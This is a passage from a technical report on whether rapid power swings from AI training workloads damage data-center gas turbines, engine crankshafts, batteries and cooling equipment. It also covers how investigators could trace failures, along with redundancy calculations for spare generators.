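Here df/dt is how fast the frequency changes, in hertz per second. ΔP is the gap between the power the turbines produce and the power the load draws, f₀ is the normal frequency, and S is the combined rating of the machines. H, the inertia constant, is the energy in the spinning rotors at normal speed divided by S, in seconds.

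Take ten 40 MVA turbines, or 400 MVA in all, with H = 4 seconds. Their rotors hold 1,600 megajoules. If the load jumps by 100 MW, it takes 100 megajoules out of them in the first second, or about 6% of the total. Energy depends on the square of speed, so the speed falls by about half that percentage, or 3%. In the equation,

100 × 60 / (2 × 4 × 400) = 1.9 hertz per second.

The example campus happens to give the same figure. Suppose it is supplied by 1,000 MVA of turbines with the same inertia, which steadily produce its average load of 750 MW. The load is 250 MW above that average for one second and 250 MW below it for the next, so the frequency falls by 1.9 hertz and then rises by the same amount, moving between about 59.1 and 60.9 hertz. The normal US range is 59.9 to 60.1 hertz. On a grid with 100,000 MVA of similar machines, the same imbalance would move the frequency a hundredth as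 fast.

The governor, which controls the fuel valve, responds too slowly to do much about such a short swing. According to *Fast Frequency Response Potential of Data Centers through Workload Modulation* (2025), rotor inertia acts in the first few hundred milliseconds after a disturbance, and governors respond within several seconds. The load on the example campus reverses after one second, so a governor that responds a second late would add fuel just as the load drops and make the frequency swing larger.

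### What simulations of isolated sites found

*A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) simulated a 300 MW data center with no grid connection. The simulation took the power profile of one machine with NVIDIA GB200 chips while it trained a model, and scaled it up to the whole site. The load varied between about 200 and 300 MW. The table shows how different on-site supplies performed under this load.

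| On-site supply | Result |
|---|---|
| Eight 40 MVA gas turbines | Prolonged frequency deviations, up to 61.5 Hz |
| Ten 40 MVA gas turbines | Better, but still large swings |
| Nine turbines and a 50 MVA battery and solar system that follows the site's frequency | Large swings remained |
| Four turbines and a 200 MVA battery and solar system that sets the site's frequency | Voltage and frequency stayed within acceptable limits |
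| A 350 MVA battery and solar system that sets the frequency, with no turbines | 59.9 to 60.25 Hz |

Eight turbines can just meet the peak load, but they can't hold the frequency. Adding two more helps only modestly, as the swing equation would suggest, because a quarter more spinning mass lowers the initial rate of change of frequency by a fifth. The extra turbines also add cost, and air-quality regulators may be reluctant to approve them.

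The team advises against running an AI training site on gas turbines alone unless software or the chips themselves smooth the load aggressively. It warns that the frequency swings and repeated torque could shorten the machines' lives considerably. This warning is an engineering judgment, because the simulations cover voltage and frequency but not stress, temperature or fatigue. Ghosh and his co-authors call the case conservative because scaling up one machine assumes that every server at the site changes power at the same moment.

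Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Profile Screening and Frequency-Secure Operating Limit Derivation for Data Center Microgrids*, asked how large a load swing a given generator can take. Their method starts with a test in which the load on the generator rises or falls by 150 kW. The generator's response is almost proportional to the size of the step, so an engineer can break any load profile into small steps, scale the test response for each one and add the results to predict the frequency.

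The method then labels each 10-second stretch of the profile green, yellow or red. Green means the frequency stays within limits, red means it probably doesn't, and yellow means a detailed simulation is needed to decide. The method was tested on a simulated 2.5 MVA diesel generator with eight different inertia and governor settings, using 14 synthetic AI load profiles. About 95% of the 40,208 stretches came out green or red, and none of the green ones broke the limits in the detailed simulation. Screening an hour of load took 1.2 seconds, compared with 136 seconds for the full simulation.

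The load limits are more useful for judging a site. A single load step had to stay below a limit of 192 to 381 kW (8% to 15% of the generator's rating), depending on the settings, to keep the frequency between 59.4 and 60.6 hertz and its rate of change below 1 hertz per second. If the load dropped and then came back, as it does in every training step, the limit fell to between 135 and 282 kW (5% to 11%). The governor is still responding to the drop when the load returns, so the two disturbances add up. They had little effect on each other once they were 1.6 to 2.1 seconds apart.

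The example campus swings by 50% of its generators' rating, with one second between changes. A fleet of such diesel generators would therefore face swings four to nine times the safe size. The same fine-tuning workload broke the limits with three of the eight settings and stayed within them with three others. Yang and colleagues tested the method only against simulations, and M.C. Dean, an engineering contractor, sponsored the work and employs two of its authors. The method also doesn't assess stress in the crankshaft, so a green label means the power will stay on but doesn't show that the engine will last.

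### How load swings could crack a gas turbine

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and passes the hot gas over rows of blades that turn the shaft. When the load rises, the governor adds fuel and the gas gets hotter. The thin edges of a blade heat faster than its thick core, which restrains their expansion and puts both under stress. Cooling reverses the stress. Repeating this cycle often enough causes thermal fatigue, which cracks blades, vanes and the metal liners of the combustor, where the fuel burns.

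Metal takes time to warm up, though, which protects a turbine from the fastest swings. Suppose a part needs 10 seconds to complete about two thirds of a temperature change. If the gas switches between two temperatures every second, the part's temperature swings only 5% as far as it would if the change lasted. If the gas stays at each temperature for 11 seconds, the part's temperature swings 50% as far. The 10 seconds are only an illustration, since a thin blade edge responds faster and a thick rotor disc far more slowly. But for thermal fatigue, the deep dips 22 seconds apart in the published training trace probably matter more than the one-second swings of the example campus, and job starts and sudden stops matter more still.

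The most damaging event is often a trip, in which the protection system cuts the fuel at once. A trip from full load uses up as much cyclic life as eight normal starts, according to TWI's *What are the factors influencing maintenance intervals for gas turbines*. Load swings could cause trips in at least two ways. A fault in a training job can remove most of the load in a fraction of a second, so the turbine speeds up until its protection system trips it. Low-emission combustors also burn such a lean mixture that a sudden cut in fuel can blow out the flame. Even without a blowout, an unsteady flame can cause pressure pulses that crack the combustor liner.

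Hot metal under constant load also stretches slowly, which engineers call creep. Maunand (2005) writes that a local temperature rise of around ten degrees in the metal cuts its resistance to creep to between 50% and 70% of the initial value. Running above normal full load therefore wears blades out quickly, and TWI estimates that it shortens their life by a factor of more than six. But load swings don't necessarily make creep worse. The turbines at the example campus would average 75% of full load, and TWI notes that a simple gas turbine at about 80% load can run up to 10% cooler at the inlet. Creep is a concern mainly at a site with no spare capacity, where every peak pushes the turbines above normal full load.

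Speed changes can also crack blades by making them resonate. Gas flows unevenly around the turbine, so a blade gets a fixed number of pushes in each revolution. With four pushes per revolution at 60 revolutions a second, it gets 240 pushes a second, and designers keep the blade's natural frequencies away from that number. At 61.5 revolutions a second, the highest speed in the simulation with eight turbines, it would get 246. A blade with a natural frequency of 246 hertz would be safe at normal speed but vibrate strongly at the higher one. On the example campus, the turbines would pass through any such speed twice in every two-second cycle, or 86,400 times a day, but only briefly each time.

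Valves wear as they move. If the governor responds to every swing, the fuel valve and its actuator make 43,200 full movements a day, and the adjustable vanes that control the airflow may do the same. These parts were built for the small corrections of a power station with a fairly steady load. An engineer can set the governor not to respond to small or brief changes in speed, which reduces wear on the valve but lets the frequency vary more. Worn valves make the fuel control less accurate, which can lead to overheating or a trip, but they don't crack turbines directly.

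### How load steps could break a crankshaft

A piston engine's crankshaft twists back and forth even under a steady load, because each cylinder pushes on it separately. Makers reduce this twisting with heavy flywheels and dampers. They can also choose a soft coupling between the engine and the generator so that the combined shaft doesn't resonate with the cylinders' firing.

A load step hits the generator end first. The generator suddenly resists more while the engine keeps driving it as before, so the shaft and coupling twist further. Like a spring under a sudden load, a shaft with little damping overshoots to about twice its final deflection. The speed of the step is as important as its size. If the shaft's natural frequency is 10 hertz, a step that takes 10 milliseconds causes almost the full overshoot, while a smooth ramp of 100 milliseconds, one full period of the vibration, leaves almost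 no vibration.

Gas engines are also vulnerable because most large ones use a turbocharger, which takes time to deliver more air. If the governor adds fuel before the air arrives, the mixture can ignite too early and sharply raise the pressure in the cylinder. If the mixture becomes too lean, a cylinder misfires. Either event adds an irregular push to a crankshaft that is already absorbing a load step. In a four-stroke engine running at 720 revolutions a minute, a misfiring cylinder disturbs the shaft six times a second, a frequency the damper may not be tuned for.

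Repeated load steps could therefore plausibly break a crankshaft, especially in a small engine that carries a large part of the load. The usual advice is to size load steps to the maker's limits, but those limits generally apply to occasional steps followed by time to recover, and the example campus allows only one second for recovery.

### What the makers' maintenance rules leave out

Turbine makers already have rules for how much life changes in operation use up. *Cyclic Peaking and Starting Factors* (2012), from PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern US, explains the two main approaches. General Electric (GE) counts starts and running hours separately, and an inspection is due when either count reaches its limit. Some other makers convert each start into extra running hours and keep a single total.

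A common formula of the single-total kind, which the insurer AEGIS (2025) gives for steam turbines, is

equivalent hours = actual hours + 25 × starts.

A turbine that runs for 8,000 hours would accumulate 8,500 equivalent hours with 20 starts, or 13,000 with 200 starts. GE instead applies factors to the hours or starts when conditions are harsh. Combined Cycle Journal's *Updating calculations of maintenance intervals, factored hours* gives an example in which running at peak output doubles the count, cutting an inspection interval from 8,000 to 4,000 hours. GE's standard rotor interval is 5,000 factored starts or 200,000 factored hours, according to Combined Cycle Journal's *Are your GE B/E-Class hot parts and rotor really near*.

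Load swings don't count toward any of these totals. A turbine running nonstop at the example campus would go through 15.8 million swings a year but start only once. By the standard count, its rotor inspection would not be due for nearly 23 years.

The formula for steam turbines gives a rough idea of how much that omission might matter. Over a day, the example campus's swings would double the rate of aging if each did 1/45,000 as much damage as a start. Deep dips 22 seconds apart, or about 3,900 a day, would double it if each did about 1/4,100 as much damage as a start. Those fractions are small enough to be worrying, but fatigue damage falls so steeply at low stress that the true fractions could be far smaller. None of the published rules gives a value for them.

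Some guidance is starting to account for changing loads. *Methods to Establish Turbo Generator Outage Intervals* (2022) describes a calculation for generators that includes load changes alongside service hours, starts and time on turning gear (the slow rotation that keeps an idle shaft straight). AEGIS warns that the usual formulas assume mostly steady operation, and that trips, low-load running and more frequent cycling can shorten a steam turbine's life. EPRI research on fossil-fuel plants also found that cycling causes new kinds of damage and faster wear. Those plants cycle over hours or days, so the research supports the general point that changing loads add wear, but it can't be used to predict the effect of one-second swings.

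The maker's written maintenance interval and warranty may not apply to an isolated AI site. Before anything breaks, a buyer or lender would benefit from asking the maker what size and number of load changes the interval assumes, and from having one machine opened for an early inspection.

### Aircraft-derived turbines, heavy-frame turbines and piston engines

Developers in a hurry often choose aircraft-derived turbines, which adapt jet engines to drive a generator. Ghosh and colleagues describe packages of 10 to 40 MW, some of which can be ready within a day of reaching the site, although delivery takes 18 to 24 months. Their light, thin parts heat evenly and tolerate frequent starts well, but also give the turbines little inertia. In many designs the compressor sits on a separate shaft from the turbine that drives the generator, which leaves even less spinning mass to steady the frequency.

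Heavy-frame turbines are designed for power stations and are typically much larger, at 100 to 300 MW. Their heavy rotors resist changes in speed better, but their thick metal heats slowly and unevenly, so starts and trips stress it more. A site with only a few large units also loses a lot of its supply when one stops.

Gas piston engines supply 5 to 18 MW each. The same paper estimates that they can change their output by more than 100% of their rating in a minute, compared with 10% to 15% for the smaller gas turbines. It also estimates that they start in 30 seconds to five minutes, while the turbines take about ten minutes. Engines are therefore better for load changes that last minutes. Neither machine can follow a swing that lasts a second, since even at 100% a minute an engine would need 30 seconds to change its output by half its rating. Engines also have more moving parts to wear, and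 a 1,000 MW site would need at least 56 of them.

A used machine's history may matter more than its type. *Data center providers are turning to old jet engines* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that xAI is installing eight turbines made from retired jet engines. Rented turbines may also have worked at several sites. A crack can start in one job and grow large enough to see in the next, so the load at the data center may have enlarged a crack that was already there.

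xAI's purchases suggest that it still considers turbines workable. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk spent estimated $1 billion on an energy company*, reports that Musk bought APR Energy, which owns more than a gigawatt of trailer-mounted turbines. This doesn't count for much against the story of the cracks. A company that badly needs power might accept a few damaged turbines, and one that has put batteries between its turbines and its chips may no longer have the problem.

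### Which explanations fit the reported damage

The power swings at Colossus could have been large enough to harm the turbines. At the 667-watt swing per H100 chip cited earlier, the power draw of 100,000 chips working in step would swing by about 67 MW. If 240 MW of turbines had carried that load without batteries or a useful grid connection, each turbine's output would have swung by 28% of its rating, or 14% above and below the average. That exceeds the general guideline of 10% for shaft torque. With an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds, the frequency would initially have changed by about 2 hertz per second. The 240 MW figure dates from after the launch, so the early turbines may have had less total capacity and larger swings relative to it.

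How serious the Memphis cracks were, and what probably caused them, depends on where they were. Routine inspections often find small cracks in combustor liners, and technicians can often repair them. If the Memphis cracks were in the liners, they might be no worse than those at any heavily used power plant. If the load contributed to them, it most likely did so through thermal fatigue from trips and job stops. Cracked blades could also result from thermal fatigue, or from overheating or vibration at abnormal speeds. A cracked rotor or coupling would be far more serious and would suggest torsional stress.

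At the small UK sites, a single turbine may have carried most of the load, so even a modest cluster could have caused load swings that were large relative to the turbine's capacity. Cunningham's account is therefore plausible if the sites were running synchronized training jobs and had no strong grid connection.

Of the reported failures, the broken crankshafts best fit their proposed cause, load steps. Load steps act directly on a crankshaft, small engines have little inertia, and several people reported the same kind of failure. But crankshafts also break because of poor alignment, worn bearings or a failed damper, all of which are more likely at a hastily built site. If several engines of one model broke at the same point on the shaft, at sites with different installers, that would be much stronger evidence for load steps than several isolated reports.

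The most useful missing fact about Colossus is when the cracks formed. If they appeared while the generators powered the chips directly, and no new ones formed once the Megapack batteries began smoothing the load, load swings would be the most likely cause. If turbines kept cracking even with a nearly steady load, the cause would more likely be heat, poor maintenance or damage from an earlier job.

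## Checking whether load swings harm the cooling system

Malik's article mentions cooling damage but doesn't identify a site or a failed part. It does mention a pump, but only as an example from Jason Hoffman of the data-center builder Switch of something that costs little compared with lost computing time. Judging the claim therefore has to start with how cooling equipment responds to a load swing. The swing can reach the equipment as heat from the chips or as a disturbance in the electricity that runs the pumps, fans and compressors.

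### The equipment between the chip and the outdoor air

Each liquid-cooled chip has a cold plate on top, a metal plate with fine channels that coolant flows through. The warm coolant then flows to a heat exchanger, usually in a coolant distribution unit (CDU), a cabinet that also contains pumps and a control valve. Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026) explains that the heat exchanger passes the heat to the building's water loop without mixing the two liquids.

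A dry cooler cools the building's water loop, called the facility loop, by blowing outdoor air over finned pipes, and a cooling tower cools it by evaporating water. A chiller is a refrigeration machine whose compressor lets it cool water below the outdoor temperature. Oracle uses dry coolers and closed-loop chillers. According to a data sheet from the manufacturer LiquidStack (2026), a CDU that removes 1.2 MW of heat circulates up to 1,500 liters a minute, and its pumps draw only 23 kW.

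### How far the coolant warms in one second

The chip itself heats and cools almost as fast as its power changes. *Balance of power* (Gan and Ranganathan, 2025) reports that the hottest spot on one of Google's AI chips swung by about 20 °C during a training workload. Software that nearly halved the power swings cut the temperature swing to about 10 °C. Gan and Ranganathan warn that such temperature swings can warp parts of the chip and change the thermal interface material, which conducts heat from the chip to the cold plate. If that material degrades, the chip runs hotter with the same coolant, and an operator could mistake this for a cooling fault.

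The coolant's temperature changes far less, because there is so much more material to heat:

temperature change = energy / heat capacity.

Suppose the LiquidStack unit serves racks that behave like the example campus, drawing 600 kW and 1,200 kW in turn for one second each. In each high second, they release 300 kJ more heat than average. The unit holds 79 liters of coolant on the rack side, and it takes about 4 kJ to warm one liter by 1 °C. If nothing else absorbed the heat, the coolant would warm by

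300 / (79 × 4) = 0.95 °C

and then cool by the same amount in the next second. The pipes and racks contain coolant too. With 400 liters in all, the change would be only 0.2 °C.

For longer swings, the calculation also has to include the heat the flowing coolant carries away. At 1,500 liters a minute, a lasting change of 600 kW alters the temperature of the coolant returning from the racks by 6 °C, so a temporary change of the same size can't alter it by more than that. The table assumes constant flow and supply temperature, and thorough mixing.

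| Time at each power level | Temperature swing with 79 liters | Temperature swing with 400 liters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.9 °C | 0.2 °C |
| 11 seconds | 5.6 °C | 2.0 °C |
| 1 minute | 6.0 °C | 5.7 °C |

The last column is probably more realistic. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (Sunkara, 2026) estimates that eight GPUs, together with their cold plates, other metal and coolant, have a heat capacity of 12 kJ per degree. At 700 watts per GPU, 1.2 MW of GPUs would have the same heat capacity as about 640 liters of coolant. The mixing assumption is more optimistic, because warm and cool stretches of coolant can travel some way along a pipe before they blend.

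One-second swings therefore almost disappear before they reach the facility loop. Deep dips 22 seconds apart could still change the rack coolant's temperature by a couple of degrees, enough for a CDU's controls to react. Checkpoint pauses last tens of seconds, according to the Uptime Institute, so part of their effect reaches the facility loop. The chillers mainly have to respond to job starts, job stops and faults that last for minutes.

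These temperature changes are too small to crack steel pipes. A stainless steel pipe that can't expand gains about 3 megapascals of stress per degree, so even a 6 °C swing adds less than 20 megapascals. Stainless steel can typically withstand alternating stresses of around 200 megapascals almost indefinitely. Seals, hose fittings and brazed joints are harder to predict. If expansion and contraction make them leak, the larger, slower temperature changes when jobs start and stop are a more likely cause than one-second swings.

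### Valves, pumps and chillers that respond too late

Slow load changes can cause trouble because the cooling controls are also slow. *Optimizing Control Chain Latency in Liquid Cooled Data Center* (2026) models a plant that cools eight 120-kilowatt racks of NVIDIA's GB200 chips. Cooling took about 40 seconds to settle after a change in valve opening, 44 to 73 seconds after a change in pump speed, and 11 to 14 minutes after a change in the cooling tower's fan speed. The faster controls were less precise. Cooling power overshot its final level by 39% after the largest change in valve opening, by at most 16% after a change in pump speed, and by a negligible amount after a change in fan speed.

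Delay and overshoot can lead to hunting, in which a valve or pump repeatedly overcorrects. For example, a valve opens too far, the coolant gets too cold, the valve closes too far, and the cycle starts again. Hunting wears out valves and their motors. Abrupt changes in flow also cause water hammer, a pressure surge that can overstress pipes, so Sunkara's controller limits how fast the flow may change.

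A control loop with a 40-second delay tends to oscillate with a period of roughly 80 to 160 seconds. The example campus's two-second cycle is much too fast to trigger this oscillation, but checkpoints or short jobs that recur every minute or two could. No measurement from 2025 or 2026 seems to show this happening. In the test that compared the GB200 model with the real plant, the servers ran at a constant load while the operators changed the target temperature.

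A chiller can wear out early if it starts and stops too often. Each start draws a large current that heats the motor, so makers limit starts per hour. The Uptime Institute's Talib (2025), in *The intelligent loop*, warns that AI clusters can cause "excessive chiller cycling", particularly at sites that mix air and liquid cooling, but gives no data. *Designing for AI Workloads*, from ASME, the US mechanical engineering society, also warns of stress on cooling loops and CDUs. STULZ's *Sizing cooling for AI workloads correctly* claims that standard liquid cooling is already reaching its limits. STULZ sells cooling equipment, and its example is a load that changes within milliseconds, the kind of change coolant smooths out best.

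Sunkara simulated giving the cooling controls 20 to 60 seconds' notice of new jobs. This cut the time racks spent above the temperature at which chips slow themselves down from 45% to 19%. But no operator would accept a plant that overheats 45% of the time, so the simulated plant was probably overloaded. The simulation also advanced in two-second steps, which are too coarse to represent the example campus's swings.

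Supercomputers are a better guide because they combine liquid cooling with large load swings. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, the Summit supercomputer's power draw could swing by as much as 7 MW in less than a minute, according to the laboratory's computing facility, OLCF. Engineers planned for swings of about 18 MW at its successor, Frontier. The Exascale Computing Project's *Frontier* calls the stable supply temperature this required "kind of unique". *Co-Design Optimization for Data Center Cooling System via Digital Twin* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) models Frontier's plant with a maximum coolant flow of 450 kilograms a second. Even at that flow, a lasting 18 MW change would alter the return temperature by about 11 °C. The equipment's limit is 45 °C, so the plant has to adjust to changes of that size.

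*Providing Thermal Stability for an Exascale Supercomputer*, by Grant, Bortot and colleagues, describes the basic difficulty at Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer. The primary cooling loops respond in minutes, while the components undergo thermal stress in seconds. The Oak Ridge engineers treated this as a design and control problem. An AI site with cooling sized only for a steady load may handle it less well.

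### Voltage dips and distortion

A voltage dip can stop a cooling motor in a fraction of a second, and the coolant does not buffer the motor against it. Chiller compressors and cooling tower fans typically have motors connected directly to the grid, according to *EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (2026), and protective relays disconnect them when the voltage falls too low. Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, finds that cooling increasingly runs through variable-speed drives, which are electronics that control a motor's speed. These drives can also stop during a dip, and *Identifiability-Guided Composite Load Modeling of AI Data Centers* (2026) models them as stopping below a set voltage and restarting when it recovers.

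The torque of a directly connected motor falls with the square of the voltage, so at 70% of normal voltage the motor produces 49% of its normal torque. It slows down or stalls, then draws several times its normal current as it speeds up again, so repeated dips can overheat the windings. Distorted voltage also heats the windings without adding useful torque. Some of this distortion comes from the cooling system itself. *Comparison of Open-Source PSCAD EMT Models for Large-Scale AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that its drives draw an uneven current. As a rule of thumb, motor insulation lasts half as long for every 10 °C increase in temperature.

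Ordinary load swings are unlikely to cause a 30% voltage dip on a strong grid. Dips that deep usually come from short circuits on power lines. Cheerla describes a fault on PJM's grid on 22 July 2026 that led data centers drawing about 3,800 MW to switch to backup power. The first sites to switch raised the voltage on the network, which caused others to switch too. Sudden changes in load can therefore disturb the supply to neighboring sites, but these changes were triggered by a fault and were much larger than a typical training swing.

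An isolated site is more exposed. In the earlier calculation for the example campus, the frequency moved between about 59.1 and 60.9 hertz every two seconds. The speed of a directly connected motor would vary by about 1.6% either side of normal, and its load by about 5%, because the power needed to turn a fan or centrifugal pump rises with the cube of its speed. These changes are small, but they would happen 43,200 times a day and might damage worn belts or couplings. A variable-speed drive largely shields its motor from them.

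A loss of cooling is a more urgent danger. If the facility water stopped while the racks drew 1,200 kW, 400 liters of coolant would warm by 0.75 °C a second. The metal in the racks would slow the warming, but the operator would still have only about a minute before the coolant was 20 °C hotter.

### Cooling outages with other causes

On 28 November 2025, a cooling failure at a CyrusOne data center in Aurora, Illinois, halted trading on markets run by the exchange operator CME for more than 10 hours. CyrusOne said that staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, which overloaded the cooling system. CME said that the first repair attempts made the problem worse and that several chillers eventually failed. The site never lost power (Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025)).

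Carrier Management adds that Aurora was running on older systems, and Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* classifies the outage as a single-point failure, meaning one fault was enough to bring the site down. Neither company blamed the computing load. So several broken chillers at an AI site would not be evidence of load swings until someone had checked the maintenance records.

In slides from a meeting, Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025) reported that a UPS failure at its New York site had shut down all the chillers and water pumps, and the data center overheated. Engineers traced the failure to a blown inverter, the part of a UPS that produces alternating current. They did not yet know why it blew, or why all three sets of chillers and pumps had stopped. The case shows that one electrical fault can disable cooling equipment that is supposed to be independent, but the slides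 do not connect the fault with a load swing.

### How strong the evidence is and what to log

The evidence that load swings harm cooling is much weaker than the evidence for batteries or shafts. For batteries, Malik has a named source, and cell tests make early wear believable in some designs. For shafts, engineers can at least calculate the stress. For cooling, there seems to be neither a confirmed case nor a published calculation of wear. Gan and Ranganathan list rectifiers, transformers, generators, cables and busways as examples of data center equipment at risk. The list isn't meant to be complete, but it omits pumps and chillers, which would have fit naturally there.

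A site can fill much of this gap with its own records.

| What to log | How often | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant temperature and flow on both sides of the CDU | Every second | Which load swings get through to the facility loop |
| Valve position and pump speed | Every second | Hunting, and how far the valve travels in a day |
| Chiller starts and stops | Every event | More starts than the maker allows |
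| Voltage at the cooling equipment | Continuous waveform | Dips and distortion |
| Drive fault codes | Every event | Trips caused by the power supply |
| Motor winding temperature | Every minute | Overheating from repeated starts or distortion |

Talib recommends temperature, pressure and flow sensors every five to ten racks. The chips' own temperature controls can't replace these sensors because the controls use filtered readings that miss the fastest peaks, as *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* points out. The cooling log must use the same clock as the power recorder and the job scheduler.

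If valve movements or chiller starts regularly follow job starts and checkpoints while the voltage stays normal, the load swings are reaching the cooling equipment as heat. If several drives trip within the same second, the power supply is the more likely cause, and the voltage record should show whether the dip began on the grid or at the site. A chiller that starts just as often in weeks without training probably has a bad control setting or is too large for its load.

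## Finding the cause of a failure and the outage that followed

When a machine breaks at a site with large load swings, the swings may not be the cause. To blame them, an investigator has to show that they reached the broken part, could cause this kind of damage, and shortened the part's life. Many recorders overwrite their detailed data within days or weeks, and technicians in a hurry to restart may clean the broken pieces or fit them back together, which rubs away evidence. The investigator's first job is therefore to copy the records and store the pieces dry and untouched.

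### Matching the power record to the machine's own record

A machine's control system typically logs speed, vibration, temperatures, fuel valve position and trips. Plotting these against the site's power record shows whether the machine responded to the load, but only if the clocks agree. On the example campus, a one-second error would make every rise in load look like a fall. A sudden event that appears in both records, such as a trip, helps align the two.

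If the load changes first and the speed and fuel valve position follow, the load is causing those changes. If the valve moves back and forth while the load is steady, the fault is more likely in the fuel system or the controls.

The load at the moment of the break is weak evidence for or against fatigue, because a part weakened over millions of cycles may break during a quiet hour. The investigator needs the load history since the part was new, or since an inspection last found it sound. The stress calculations for shafts can then show whether the load swings could have used up the part's life in that time. If the calculated life is 200 years and the part lasted four months, either something other than the swings broke it or the stress model is badly wrong.

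### Reading the fracture surface

A fatigue crack often leaves curved lines called beach marks, which form when the load changes or the machine stops. Investigators can usually trace them back to the point where the crack began. The area that broke last looks rougher. A part that broke from a single overload has no beach marks.

The direction of a crack also helps identify its cause. Repeated twisting usually cracks a shaft at about 45 degrees to its length, while repeated bending cracks it roughly straight across. Load steps twist a crankshaft, so a crack straight across would suggest misalignment or a worn bearing rather than load steps. In the hot parts of a turbine, thermal fatigue tends to produce many short cracks filled with oxide, and creep leaves tiny holes between the grains of the metal.

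Under an electron microscope, some fatigue cracks show fine ridges called striations, often one for each stress cycle. If they are 0.2 micrometers apart on average along a crack 10 millimeters deep, the crack took about 50,000 cycles to grow. That is 28 hours of load swings on the example campus or 137 years of daily starts, so starts alone could not have grown the crack. But a shaft that bends slightly once per turn, at 60 turns a second, would reach 50,000 cycles in 14 minutes, so an investigator can't tell from the count whether load swings or ordinary vibration grew the crack. The count also leaves out the time before the crack formed, and many cracks show no clear striations. Beach marks that match the dates of known shutdowns are often more useful for dating a crack.

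### Reading the battery log

The most useful figure in a battery's log is the total energy it has discharged. In a month of smoothing, the 83 MWh backup battery on the example campus would go through about 1,080 equivalent full cycles. If a similar battery failed after a month and had discharged only 20 times its capacity, cycling didn't wear it out.

A log of one-minute averages can hide a battery's cycling, because the charges and discharges within each minute cancel out and the battery looks idle. A running total of energy discharged avoids this problem if the battery's electronics update it many times a second.

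Comparing the cells narrows the cause further. Cells in a string all carry the same current, so one weak cell among healthy neighbors suggests a defect or a bad connection. Wear that is worst in the warmest part of the cabinet suggests poor cooling. Heavy cycling and a hot room both wear all the cells fairly evenly, so telling them apart requires the energy total and the temperature record.

### Comparing identical machines on a steadier load

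A rental company or manufacturer, unlike the operator of a single site, can check whether identical machines with similar running hours crack less often where the load is steadier.

A difference in failures between two small groups of machines can be due to chance. Suppose three of ten turbines crack at a training site and none of ten identical ones crack elsewhere. If the load made no difference, all three cracks would occur at the training site about 11% of the time. If there were five cracks, all five would occur there less than 2% of the time.

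Training sites differ from ordinary power stations in more than their load, because they also tend to be new and hastily built. A better comparison is a site that the same contractor built just as fast but that only serves users' requests. Technicians have to inspect the machines at both sites equally closely, because people find more cracks where they expect them.

### Rival explanations

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it |
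|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | A pore or foreign particle where the crack began; failures in one production batch, including at sites with steady loads |
| Rushed commissioning | Failure soon after startup; misalignment, loose bolts, wrong control settings or missing test results |
| Hard-worked rental machine | A crack that earlier inspection photographs already show; many running hours and overdue inspections |
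| Poor maintenance | Dirty oil, clogged filters, worn bearings or gaps in the service log |
| Grid disturbance | A voltage dip just before the failure, which neighboring sites also recorded |
| Load swings | Fatigue in a part that the swings are known to stress; damage that grows with hours of training and slows when the load is smoother |

Several of these are common wherever companies build quickly. The Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) describes owners who responded to equipment shortages by buying second-hand machines or substitute components from suppliers with no track record in data centers. The institute believes this contributed to several failures. In its early 2026 survey, 92% of 220 respondents said human error had played at least a minor part in their significant outages. Failure to follow procedures was the most common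 form, and installation mistakes also ranked high.

A failure may have two causes. For example, a small casting flaw might be harmless under a steady load but grow into a crack under load swings. Both caused the failure, because the part would have survived if either the flaw or the swings had been absent. The investigator should say how long the part would probably have lasted with each problem alone, because the repair bill and the remedy depend on it.

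At sites isolated from the grid, investigators can rule out grid disturbances from the start. The public evidence on the Memphis and UK turbines doesn't rule out any of the other explanations in the table.

### How a broken part becomes an outage

One broken machine should not stop a well-designed site. If eleven generators share a load that ten can just carry, and one trips, the other ten go from about 91% of their rating to 100%. If the eleventh is idle when one of the ten trips, batteries have to cover the lost output until the eleventh starts, which takes about ten minutes for a smaller gas turbine.

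An outage usually requires a second fault. The spare generator may fail to start, a transfer switch may stick, or the battery may be worn or half empty. Load swings can cause more than one of these faults at once, because they stress the generators and also drain and age the batteries. A site could run for months with a weak battery and no visible trouble, then lose power the first time a generator trips.

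A site that loses a tenth of its power supply can avoid a blackout if it cuts its computing load by a tenth within about a second. If it reacts too late, the overload slows the remaining generators until their protection trips them as well. Donnellan and colleagues point out that even a short interruption can become a long one, because computers have to restart and staff have to repair damaged equipment.

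### Can worn equipment cause an arc flash?

Malik also cites a warning from Jennifer Scanlon of UL Solutions that arc flashes could damage AI chips. In an arc flash, current jumps through the air and releases intense heat and pressure. Repeated heating and cooling can loosen a bolted electrical joint, and vibration can crack an insulator. Either fault can cause an arc in switchgear, cables, busbars or battery connections. A cracked turbine blade or crankshaft would not normally cause one.

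Damage to the chips is less direct because main switchgear usually stands in a separate room, with several converters between it and the chips. Soot, a voltage surge or sprinkler water would be more likely to harm them than the arc itself. The risk may be greater in racks supplied with 800-volt direct current, where an arc goes out less easily because the current doesn't regularly fall to zero. Alternating current in North America does so 120 times a second.

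Malik's article contains no case of a load swing leading to an arc flash. UL Solutions tests and certifies equipment, so Scanlon is well placed to know the hazard but also has a commercial interest in it. An arc often melts the spot where it started, so an investigator would look for earlier thermal images of a hot joint and the current waveform stored by the protection relay.

### Ten generators needed, eleven installed

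If each generator is out of service for a fraction q of the time, and the generators fail independently, the chance that two or more of the eleven are out together is

1 − (1 − q)¹¹ − 11q(1 − q)¹⁰.

The second term is the chance that all eleven are working, and the third is the chance that exactly one is out. Power falls short 2.0% of the time when q is 2%, and 10.2% of the time when q is 5%. That increase in q means each machine is out for 11 more days a year and the site is short of power for 30 more days.

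The table extends the calculation to other numbers of spares.

| Generators installed | Time short per year, each out 2% of the time | Time short per year, each out 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67 days | 146 days |
| 11 | 7 days | 37 days |
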